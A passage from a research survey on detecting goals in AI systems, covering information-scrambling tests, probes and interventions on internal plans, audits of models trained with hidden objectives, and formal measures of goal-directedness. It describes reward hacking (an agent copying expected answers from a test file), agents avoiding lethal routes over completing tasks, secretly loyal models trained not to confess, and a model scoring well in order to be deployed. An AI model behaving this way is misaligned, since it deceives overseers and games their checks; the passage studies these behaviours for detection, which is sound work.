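2. Swap one kind of observation between copies, such as error messages. Each copy then reads realistic text about somebody else's project.
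3. Compare the outcome with that of unscrambled runs.
4. Swap less. For example, leave the agent correctly informed about whether a test failed, but give it the wrong explanation of why.
5. Continue until you find the least information that preserves the outcome.

Swapping messages is better than deleting text or replacing it with random characters, because the messages stay as varied and as common as before. Gibberish could disrupt the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

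The nearest published experiment had a different purpose, to save money. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) gave agents real software faults to repair and replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. This removed a lot of text, because tool outputs make up about 84 per cent of an average turn. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8 per cent of the problems with the placeholders, compared with 53.4 per cent with the full tool outputs. Of the five set-ups, only Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode did significantly worse, falling from 40.4 to 36.4 per cent.

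Most of that old text looks unnecessary, but the agents may still have needed the information in it. They kept their own earlier reasoning, which may have repeated the important parts, and they could reopen a file if they saw that its contents were gone. Redundancy causes the same problem in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory. If a system knows about two sources of food and can reach only one, scrambling either piece of information does no harm, but scrambling both does.

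An agent may also fail to use information that would help it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents could easily find them. They gave gpt-oss-120b everyday tasks such as managing email. In 97.5 per cent of attempts, it saw a note about a command that would display the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 per cent of attempts. Scrambling the solution would hardly have affected its success, even if it was trying hard to complete the task. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, though some agents might also regard using the solution as cheating. In command-line tasks, the same model used the solution in 11 per cent of runs on its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent on its highest, so the result of a scrambling test could also depend on how long the model reasons.

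### Running or succeeding

The result also depends on what counts as viability. If viability means that the agent keeps running, most agents will appear to need no information. The software keeps calling the model until the task is finished or time runs out, whatever the model reads. Scrambling could even prolong a run, because the agent would never finish. The value of information would then be zero or negative, as it is for the torpedo, even if the agent was pursuing its task capably.

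"Keeps running" makes more sense as a measure of persistence when an agent can die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a grid where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive. If an investigator swapped the reported positions of energy sources between agents, they would probably die sooner, so this information would count as semantic. That wouldn't show that the agents wanted to live, since they might collect energy because characters in such games usually do.

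Masumori and Ikegami made survival conflict with a task instead of scrambling anything. They told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes by a safe route and sometimes through lethal poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both cases. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials per model. Still, this kind of conflict reveals more about motives than scrambling does, because the agent can't both complete the task and avoid the poison.

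Viability can also be defined as success at a particular goal, which corrects a false negative for thermostats. Scrambling a thermostat's readings doesn't shorten its life, so it has no semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. But if viability is the time the room spends near 20°C, scrambling the readings reduces it. If the sensor distinguishes 64 equally common temperatures, each reading carries 6 bits. The thermostat needs only the information about whether the room is too cold, which is 1 bit if the room is too cold half the time.

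However, someone had to suggest 20°C as the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that begin with a goal because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system itself. They concede that a scientist also chooses the viability function in their own theory, but reply that such a function applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system must exist to achieve almost anything. This is a good reason to use viability as a general measure. But if nearly every goal requires survival, evidence that information helps a system survive can't show which goal the system has.

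*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) builds on the theory and explicitly treats an artificial system's goal as something an outsider has to specify. In its toy example, one bit determines which action keeps an agent safe, and another is irrelevant. An agent that remembers only the first bit has 1 bit of useful information, and an agent that remembers only the second has none. If the investigator had picked a goal that depended on the second bit instead, the scores would be reversed.

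### Trying several goals

An investigator can discover a system's goal by comparing several candidates, but only if the goal is among them. Suppose an investigator doesn't know the thermostat's setting and tests every temperature from 15 to 25°C as a possible goal. With correct readings, the thermostat keeps the room near 20°C, but with readings from other houses, it turns the heating on at the wrong times and the room sometimes drifts up to 25°C. Correct information therefore has a positive value for staying near 20°C and a negative value for staying near 25°C, which lets the investigator identify 20°C as the setting.

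The comparison can also distinguish between systems that do equally well. Suppose two coding agents both pass the tests they can see 90 per cent of the time. Agent A repairs the fault, while agent B copies the expected answers from the test file into the program. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the investigator scrambles | Agent A passes the real tests | Agent B passes the real tests |
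|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| The description of the fault | 40% | 88% |
| The expected answers in the test file | 85% | 20% |

Agent B needs almost no information about what is wrong with the program, so repairing the program is unlikely to be its goal. The table shows less clearly what its goal is. Agent B may be aiming for a good score, or it may have misunderstood the request and treated passing these tests as the whole task.

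Scrambling can also affect outcomes that a system isn't aiming for. If the CoinRun player saw the obstacles from a different level, it would reach the right-hand end less often. It would also collect fewer coins, because it picks some up by accident as it moves right. An investigator who looked only at the number of coins might conclude that collecting them was the player's goal. A better test would change only where the coin appears to be. This would send a coin-seeking player to the wrong place but barely change the behavior of one that just goes right.

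A longer list of candidate goals is more likely to include the real one, but also to include one that matches by chance. If an investigator tries 1,000 irrelevant outcomes and each has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted by fluke, about 50 will be accepted, so the accepted candidates need testing again on new runs. Ranking them is even harder, because passing tests, pleasing a user and saving money have no common unit, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert can measure every system's viability in bits.

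Some candidate goals require the same information. A model that wants reward needs to know what the grader rewards, and so does a model that wants power and scores well so that its developers will deploy it. Scrambling that information would hurt both models' scores equally. To tell the models apart, an investigator would have to scramble information that only one of them needs, such as whether good scores still lead to deployment.

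## Internal models of the future that guide action

A model that scores well in order to be deployed must expect good scores to lead to deployment. If that expectation is a pattern in the model's activations, an investigator could look for it, remove it and see whether the model still tries to score well.

In 1978 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined anticipatory systems. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's summary, such a system contains a predictive model of itself and its surroundings, and its present behaviour can depend on the future states in that model. The model can be very simple. Many trees, for example, begin to shed their leaves when the days get shorter, before frost can damage them. Short days don't harm a tree, but they are a good sign that winter is coming. The prediction can be wrong, and a tree beside a street lamp may keep its leaves too long.

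Rosenblueth and colleagues had already discussed prediction, but they considered only a system's inputs and outputs. Rosen's definition concerns what is inside the system, which suits neural networks because developers can record what happens inside them.

### Why agency might begin with anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think self-maintenance is enough for agency, because a system can repair itself after every disturbance without preparing for the next one. Returning to a stable pattern is even weaker evidence of agency, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do it.

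In this scheme, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it depends on. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep or restore the conditions for its own survival. This definition is narrow because it excludes every other goal. Agency begins when the system chooses how to deal with its surroundings based on what may happen next. The scheme's account of error comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who holds that every such choice rests on an assumption about the world and fails if that assumption is false.

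They also require the system to produce and revise its predictive model itself, so a regulator running a designer's forecasting software doesn't qualify. This makes sense in a theory of life but isn't necessary for detecting goals, because a chess program looks ahead even if a programmer wrote the code that does it.

### Measuring anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures, partly in response to critics such as DiFrisco, who want claims about biological agency to be testable. Measurement–Control Complementarity (MCC) is about how closely sensing and acting are linked:

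MCC = ½ × [MI(S now; A later | I, V) + MI(A now; S later | I, V)]

S is what the system senses, A is what it does, I is its internal state and V is its viability. "Later" means after a delay the investigator fixes in advance. MI is conditional mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another when I and V are already known. The first term therefore measures how much present sensing helps to predict later action, and the second measures how much present action helps to predict later sensing.

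López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that an engineered controller could score high on MCC. A neural network might instead score too low. If the variable I includes every activation, it already contains whatever the network took from its input, so the first term falls to about zero. The score would then depend on how much of the network the investigator left out of I.

The Anticipatory Modulation Index (AMI) concerns what the system does now:

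AMI = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)

L is the error in predicting the action A from the quantities after the bar, E is the state of the environment, and H is the system's history. The term I covers only internal variables that seem to represent future possibilities. The index is positive if knowing these variables improves the prediction. A positive index alone is weak evidence of anticipation, because an internal variable that merely recorded a habit would improve the prediction too.

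López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore add a paired test, which gives two numbers:

- **Predictive gain** is L₀ − L₁. L₀ is the error in predicting the system's future viability from its present surroundings and reactions, and L₁ is the error after adding the internal variables.
- **Loss under intervention** is how much worse the system becomes at acting to preserve its viability when someone disrupts those variables, compared with equally severe damage elsewhere.

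In an example with invented figures, an investigator tries to predict whether a delivery robot will run out of power during the afternoon. Predictions based on its charge and position are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Adding a pattern of activations that seems to encode the robot's route lowers this to 12 per cent, a predictive gain of 18 points. The robot normally recharges before 90 per cent of its long trips. Scrambling the pattern lowers this to 55 per cent, while scrambling an unrelated pattern by the same amount lowers it to 85 per cent. The loss under intervention is the difference between these two rates, 30 points.

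Both numbers are necessary. A battery gauge on the robot's back would help predict a power failure, but covering the gauge wouldn't change the robot's behavior if the robot never used it. Cutting the cable to the wheels would stop the robot from recharging, but that doesn't mean the cable contains a prediction. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that an internal variable that affects action without helping to predict the future may just be part of ordinary feedback.

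The comparison with other damage is important for hurricanes. The pressure at a hurricane's centre helps forecast how long the hurricane will last, and disrupting the centre would weaken the hurricane. But it would weaken because of the damage, not because it had lost information it was using.

A thermostat could pass the paired test if the investigator used room temperature in place of viability. Across many homes, knowing where each dial is set would help predict the evening's temperature, and turning the dials would change when the heating came on. The test would detect the thermostat's target even though the thermostat forecasts nothing. López-Díaz and Gershenson would still deny that it is an agent, because a person set the dial.

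They don't think any single measure is sufficient, so they would look for agency where a system scores well on MCC, AMI and their index of semantic closure together. These are still proposals, and their paper gives expected results for several kinds of system but no measurements. One proposed test is to check whether calcium oscillations inside the slime mould *Physarum* predict its movements better than current stimuli do. An experimenter would then disturb the oscillations and see whether the mould still moved adaptively.

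### Reading a plan and then disturbing it

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, use much the same two tests. They train a probe to predict a future word or action from a network's activations, then alter the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains why the probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. The paper counts something as a plan only if it causes the model to write both a particular later word and the words that prepare for it. In Claude's couplet, the activations for "rabbit" would have to cause Claude to write both that word and a line that could end with it.

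The number sequence also shows why the predictive half needs a good baseline. Anyone who can see "0, 2, 4" can predict the next number, so the activations don't improve the prediction. But a baseline can be too good, since someone who can run the model gains no predictive power by learning its plan. Predictive gain therefore always means gain over a limited forecaster, whose limits investigators have to choose.

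### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B mostly covers the predictive half of the test. The language model had to move to a goal square on a grid, choosing one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model's steps were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

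The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to label the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. On grids 11 squares wide, it labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, labelled 39.1 per cent correctly. The recovered maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls, but the best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from their true positions.

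These maps are evidence that the model represents roughly where the goal square is, but not that it has the goal of reaching the square, since a model instructed to avoid the square would need the same information.

A second probe is more relevant to aims because it predicted the model's next ten moves. It predicted them all at once, so its later predictions couldn't build on its earlier ones. The probe might still have computed a route itself, but a larger version did no better overall, which makes that less likely.

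After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but the plan probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. For longer plans, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning. With those, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guesses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid to choosing its next step. The broad picture may also have remained available in the stored vectors for the reasoning text, which the probe was not applied to.

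The agent's attraction to the useless key shows another limit of this method. The map probe had no label for keys, so it couldn't have shown whether the model represented the key. An investigator could add that label, or check whether the predicted route turns toward the key before the agent does.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the decoded map affects the model's moves. They ran the model on pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it when done at the grid tokens or at the last token before the answer. We can learn little about the decoded map from this, because replacing every layer at all the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just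 before the answer also replaces the answer.

The failures don't show that the model ignores the map either, since an intervention can have no effect because it disturbed the wrong thing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar case. A probe could read from an agent's activations how settled it was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a chosen action, the agent took that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as for random pushes. They warn against concluding that the activations play no causal role, because they tried only certain layers and directions and had no intervention known to work on that model.

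### Plans in Sokoban

The paired test works much better on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a "model-free" network, one with no built-in way to simulate the game, on 250 million moves.

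The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next step onto it, or in which direction the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. Similar probes given only the board did far worse, so the activations held predictive information that these probes could not get from the board alone. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they could read from it became more accurate. In pictures of these plans, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met.

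To test causation, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for moving along the long route to the activations at its start. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

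| Share of levels solved the long way | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, directions from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, directions from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any large disturbance can push the network off the short route. Without that control, the first row would make the probe's directions look more effective than they are. In layer 3, they still beat the random ones by more than 70 points for both kinds of route. This result is also stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, because the network carried out the plan that the researchers had written into it.

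Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read the plans in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means roughly that the player or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random, which is a fairer comparison because the number of channels is equal, reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

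Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the player's next action by editing the channels. Editing the channels for the player's own path worked 53.2 per cent of the time, but editing along the directions from an earlier probe worked only 20.7 per cent. For boxes, the rates were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The researchers think the probes had partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't guide the player. Those channels would increase the predictive gain but not the loss under intervention.

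They also found a difference between what the network had learned and what its training rewarded. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so training favored short routes. The network usually took short routes, but the strength of a planned route didn't depend on its length. It took short routes because they connected a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

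A plan has an end point, so reading the plan can help to identify a goal. In CoinRun, the end point wouldn't show whether the player's goal was the coin or the wall, because a route to the far right of a training level leads to both. But Taufeeque and colleagues also traced which objects on the board start a route. If the CoinRun player planned in a similar way, the same analysis might show whether the coin or the wall started its routes, without anyone having to move the coin.

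### The cheese and the corner

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found a goal without finding a plan in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

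Mini and colleagues studied 5,000 mazes in which the two destinations required different turns. They used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the turning point, to predict the network's choice, and were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The network therefore seems to have two goals, and the distance to the cheese helps determine which one it follows.

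About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were most active at the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these activations with ones from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the turning point changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value often made the network head toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

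This is good evidence for the causal half, but the channels mark where the cheese is now, not where the network will go. Anyone looking at the maze can see the cheese, so the channels may add little to a forecast of the network's path. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, the network might be using ordinary feedback, like a torpedo following a ship. If so, requiring a large predictive gain would be a mistake when detecting goals, because it would exclude a system that steers toward a visible target.

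Recent work looks in language models for both an internal model of the future and its influence on action. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an intervention on 250 attention heads that seem to select a model's next sub-goal. The researchers check separately whether the model switches to the new sub-goal and whether their readout of the sub-goal switches. Such interventions may not have the same effect in every context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), pushing activations in one direction made a model treat claims as factual in an empty conversation, but had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras.

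### Looking for a hidden aim

The Sokoban researchers knew what the network was supposed to do, but goals are harder to detect in a model that someone has trained to have a secret aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues audited language models for hidden objectives in 2025, and later researchers extended some of their methods to many more models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess it.

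An investigator, also a language model, then questioned each one and made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
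| Chat, plus steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best methods needed only text. The technique of simulating user messages came from Marks and colleagues' audit. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made little difference with models trained on example conversations.

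*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their supposed hidden behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half its answers to suitable prompts, and much more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so auditors may sometimes fail to find a behaviour because there is little to find.

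The paired test would probably not have found the hidden aims on its own, because an investigator has to know what to train the probe to predict. In Sokoban, the researchers could list the possible moves and label every square by letting the game run. With a secretly loyal model, an investigator would first have to suspect the loyalty and then collect examples of it. Text continuations can suggest a loyalty that nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues generated guesses using steering and tools for interpreting activations, so their results don't show how well the paired test would confirm a guess.

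The test becomes useful once an investigator suspects a specific bias, such as favouring a certain country. The investigator could train a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer, whether the answer will favour that country. If the pattern the probe detects guides the answer, removing it should make the model more neutral without making its other answers worse. Even this might reveal only a habit, because a model may flatter users or favour a country just because it learned to write that way, without expecting anything to result.

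To look for a longer-term aim, the investigator would have to test the model's expectation about consequences, such as that a good score leads to deployment. Reversing this expectation, so that the model expects a good score to prevent deployment, should make it try less hard if its goal is to be deployed, but not if its goal is only reward.

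## Behaviour that a goal would explain

Few people outside an AI company can read or alter a model's activations, but many can watch what the model does and ask whether assuming it has a goal makes its behaviour easier to predict.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour a goal would explain was enough to justify talk of goals. He distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a system from its physical make-up, from the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo,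 a Go-playing program, plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

Researchers in artificial life have tried to make this idea mathematical under the name "as-if agency". They study what it takes to treat a thermostat consistently as an agent, and leave open whether it really is one.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

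Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with beliefs. Their machine has an internal state that changes when it receives an input. An interpretation map gives each state a meaning, namely a set of probabilities for hypotheses about the outside world. These probabilities have to change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If input s moves the machine from state y to state y′, then for every hypothesis h:

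(belief in h at y) × (probability of s if h is true) = (probability of s expected at y) × (belief in h at y′)

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 on one kind of input and down by 1 on another. Suppose the inputs are heads and tails from a coin that lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. A count of k can then represent a confidence of 3ᵏ/(3ᵏ + 1) that the coin favours heads. This is 50 per cent at 0, 75 per cent at 1 and 90 per cent at 2, as Bayes' rule requires. At a count of 1, another head raises the confidence to (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9.

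The same counter might really be counting people in and out of a shop. Virgo and colleagues require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so they still allow the coin interpretation. They also allow one in which the coins land heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time and a count of 2 means 69 per cent confidence. Nothing inside the counter favours either interpretation. The test does exclude some machines, because a finite machine that can jump from any state to any other on every input allows only trivial interpretations, in which there is nothing to learn.

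A language model is even easier to interpret than the counter because its state includes the whole text so far. An investigator can choose any theory of where the text comes from, use Bayes' rule to work out what the text implies under that theory, and assign that conclusion to the state. The interpretation is consistent whatever the network computes.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a criterion for interpreting a machine as an agent with a goal. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent can't see the true state of the world but must choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. A machine counts as an agent if its states map consistently to beliefs about such a world and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. In the paper's worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted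 as its confidence that the world is in the first of two states. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, and the best action changes at exactly the same threshold.

The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether that interpretation is consistent with what happens inside the machine, whereas Dennett cared about whether the intentional stance improves predictions. Developers know a network's dynamics well enough to check this consistency, but Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so a network that only approximates it would not qualify.

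### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, which may involve chance. They imagine coupling the system to an environment that responds to its actions and sometimes registers successes that the system can't see. A policy is optimal if no other has a better chance of at least one success. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one in some such environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random.

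Suppose a machine prints 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. We can invent an environment that tosses a fair coin after each correct digit, registers a success if the coin lands heads, and stops tossing after the first wrong digit. This machine is certain to succeed eventually. A machine that gets the third digit wrong has only two tosses, so its chance is 75 per cent, and one that gets the first digit wrong has no chance. Printing 1, 0, 1, 0 forever is therefore the only optimal policy, and we can describe the original machine as pursuing success in this environment.

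The same method can make any deterministic policy the only optimum. It can't do this for a random policy. A policy that tosses a coin between two actions has the average success rate of two deterministic policies, so if it is optimal, both of them are too. A random policy can still be trivially optimal, for example in a world where success never happens.

Acting optimally for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) concludes that determinism is the only detectable mark of systems that are uniquely optimal for some goal. A language model meets this criterion if the software always picks the most probable token, but not if it picks at random, even though the weights are the same. A computer simulation of a hurricane also meets it.

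A system's behaviour can suggest the wrong beliefs even when the system has a goal. Suppose an agent wants a warning to reach somebody at least once. It sends an email that gets through nine times in ten, but it can't check whether it arrived. Its next action matters only if the email failed, so it should act as if the email failed. An observer might conclude that the agent expects emails to fail. McGregor and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour always fits beliefs updated as if success had not happened yet.

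### Limited memory

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so it is fairer to compare them with others that have the same limits. This changes the theorem. A driver who must take the second exit, but can't remember whether one has already gone by, will take the first exit if they always turn off and miss both if they never do. If they turn off with probability p at each exit, they take the second exit with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest, at 25 per cent, when p is one-half. The uniquely optimal policy among drivers without memory is therefore random.

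Memory limits can also make a goal harder to recognise partway through a task. McGregor and colleagues describe a task that begins with a special opening move and then rewards copying each signal. The best policy with a small memory needs one of its memory states for the opening, so it can't copy every signal afterwards. Someone who arrived after the opening would see the system copying signals less well than its memory allows, although no system with that memory could have done better at the whole task.

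McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't show which of the many permissible goals is a natural one. They suspect that limits on resources may help, but haven't shown how.

### Agent or device?

Preferring simple goals can also exclude contrived ones. The goal invented for the printing machine contains the machine's whole rule, so "it prints 1 and 0 in turn" is a shorter explanation of the same behaviour.

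Orseau and colleagues turned this preference into a probability. They compare two sets of explanations. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent explanation is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. Simpler explanations start with more weight. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then:

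P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The paper tests this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. The possible devices choose a move using only the last move and the contents of the next square. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities the paper reports.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
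|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it was longer and harder for a simple device to produce. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one instead. The odds favour a device by about a trillion to 1 if agents can't change goals, but they favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents can.

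The method would work well for the hurricane, because physics predicts its track better than a goal of reaching warm water does. It is less suited to the thermostat, and perhaps to the bacterium, because a short rule can also describe what each does. The bacterium's rule is "turn less often when food is increasing".

"Simple" also needs a definition. Orseau and colleagues consider measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program. But a device program can contain a general-purpose planner, so the shortest one exceeds the agent description by at most the planner's length. This limits how strongly any behaviour can support the agent explanation. They could penalise slow programs instead, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. One remedy they suggest is to count the length of the goal twice.

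With a language model, the larger difficulty is choosing which other explanations to compare with a goal. A model's weights are a very long description of its behaviour, so almost any goal looks simple in comparison. But "it continues text as a person would" is also a short explanation, and it predicts much of what a language model writes. An investigator who left it out might attribute a goal to a model that was only imitating people who have one.

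### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a score for AI systems on Dennett's idea. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, an investigator does the following:

1. Choose which actions count as decisions, and a goal defined over their outcomes.
2. Predict how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect. At each level, use the most random behaviour that does equally well, which avoids assuming anything else about the system.
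3. Keep the level that best predicts what the system really does.
4. Subtract the score of a forecaster who thinks every action is equally likely.

For a single decision, this gives:

MEG = highest average of [ln P(action | goal, competence) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

For several decisions, the method adds up the bracketed terms. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the method measures whether the result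 looks accidental. A minus sign could mark such cases.

The score could identify the CoinRun player's goal, but only from data in which the coin is sometimes on the left. Suppose, with invented figures, that the player goes right 95 per cent of the time when it could go either way. If the coin is always on the right, "go right" and "get the coin" both score 0.49. If the coin is on the left half the time, "go right" still scores 0.49, but "get the coin" scores 0 because the player moves toward the coin only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that goals that merely accompany the true one can score well until circumstances change.

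The researchers tested the method on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, its score fell. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for reaching the target also fell, because an easier success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when the method searched for a goal instead of being given one. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had set.

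The outcomes have to exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the same problem as the printing machine's invented goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. For a coding agent, an investigator could use outcomes such as whether the program works or how much money the agent spends. Like the scrambling tests, this method can miss a goal that involves something nobody thought to measure.

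The score also can't show why a system wants an outcome. One example is the model that seeks high scores only because they lead to deployment. If its actions affect deployment only through its scores, a theorem in the paper guarantees that it will look at least as directed toward its scores as toward deployment. Investigators can therefore look for goals without waiting years for the final outcome, but they may mistake a means for an end.

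To calculate MEG, an investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment, as well as record the agent's behaviour. This is easy for a mouse on a grid but may be impractical for an agent working on the open internet.

### Ability and effort

A mouse might go the wrong way because it doesn't care about cheese or because it can't smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities allow:

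goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Given how well the model can measure, it should manage 16.8 cm, but it builds one of 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67. (These figures are invented.)

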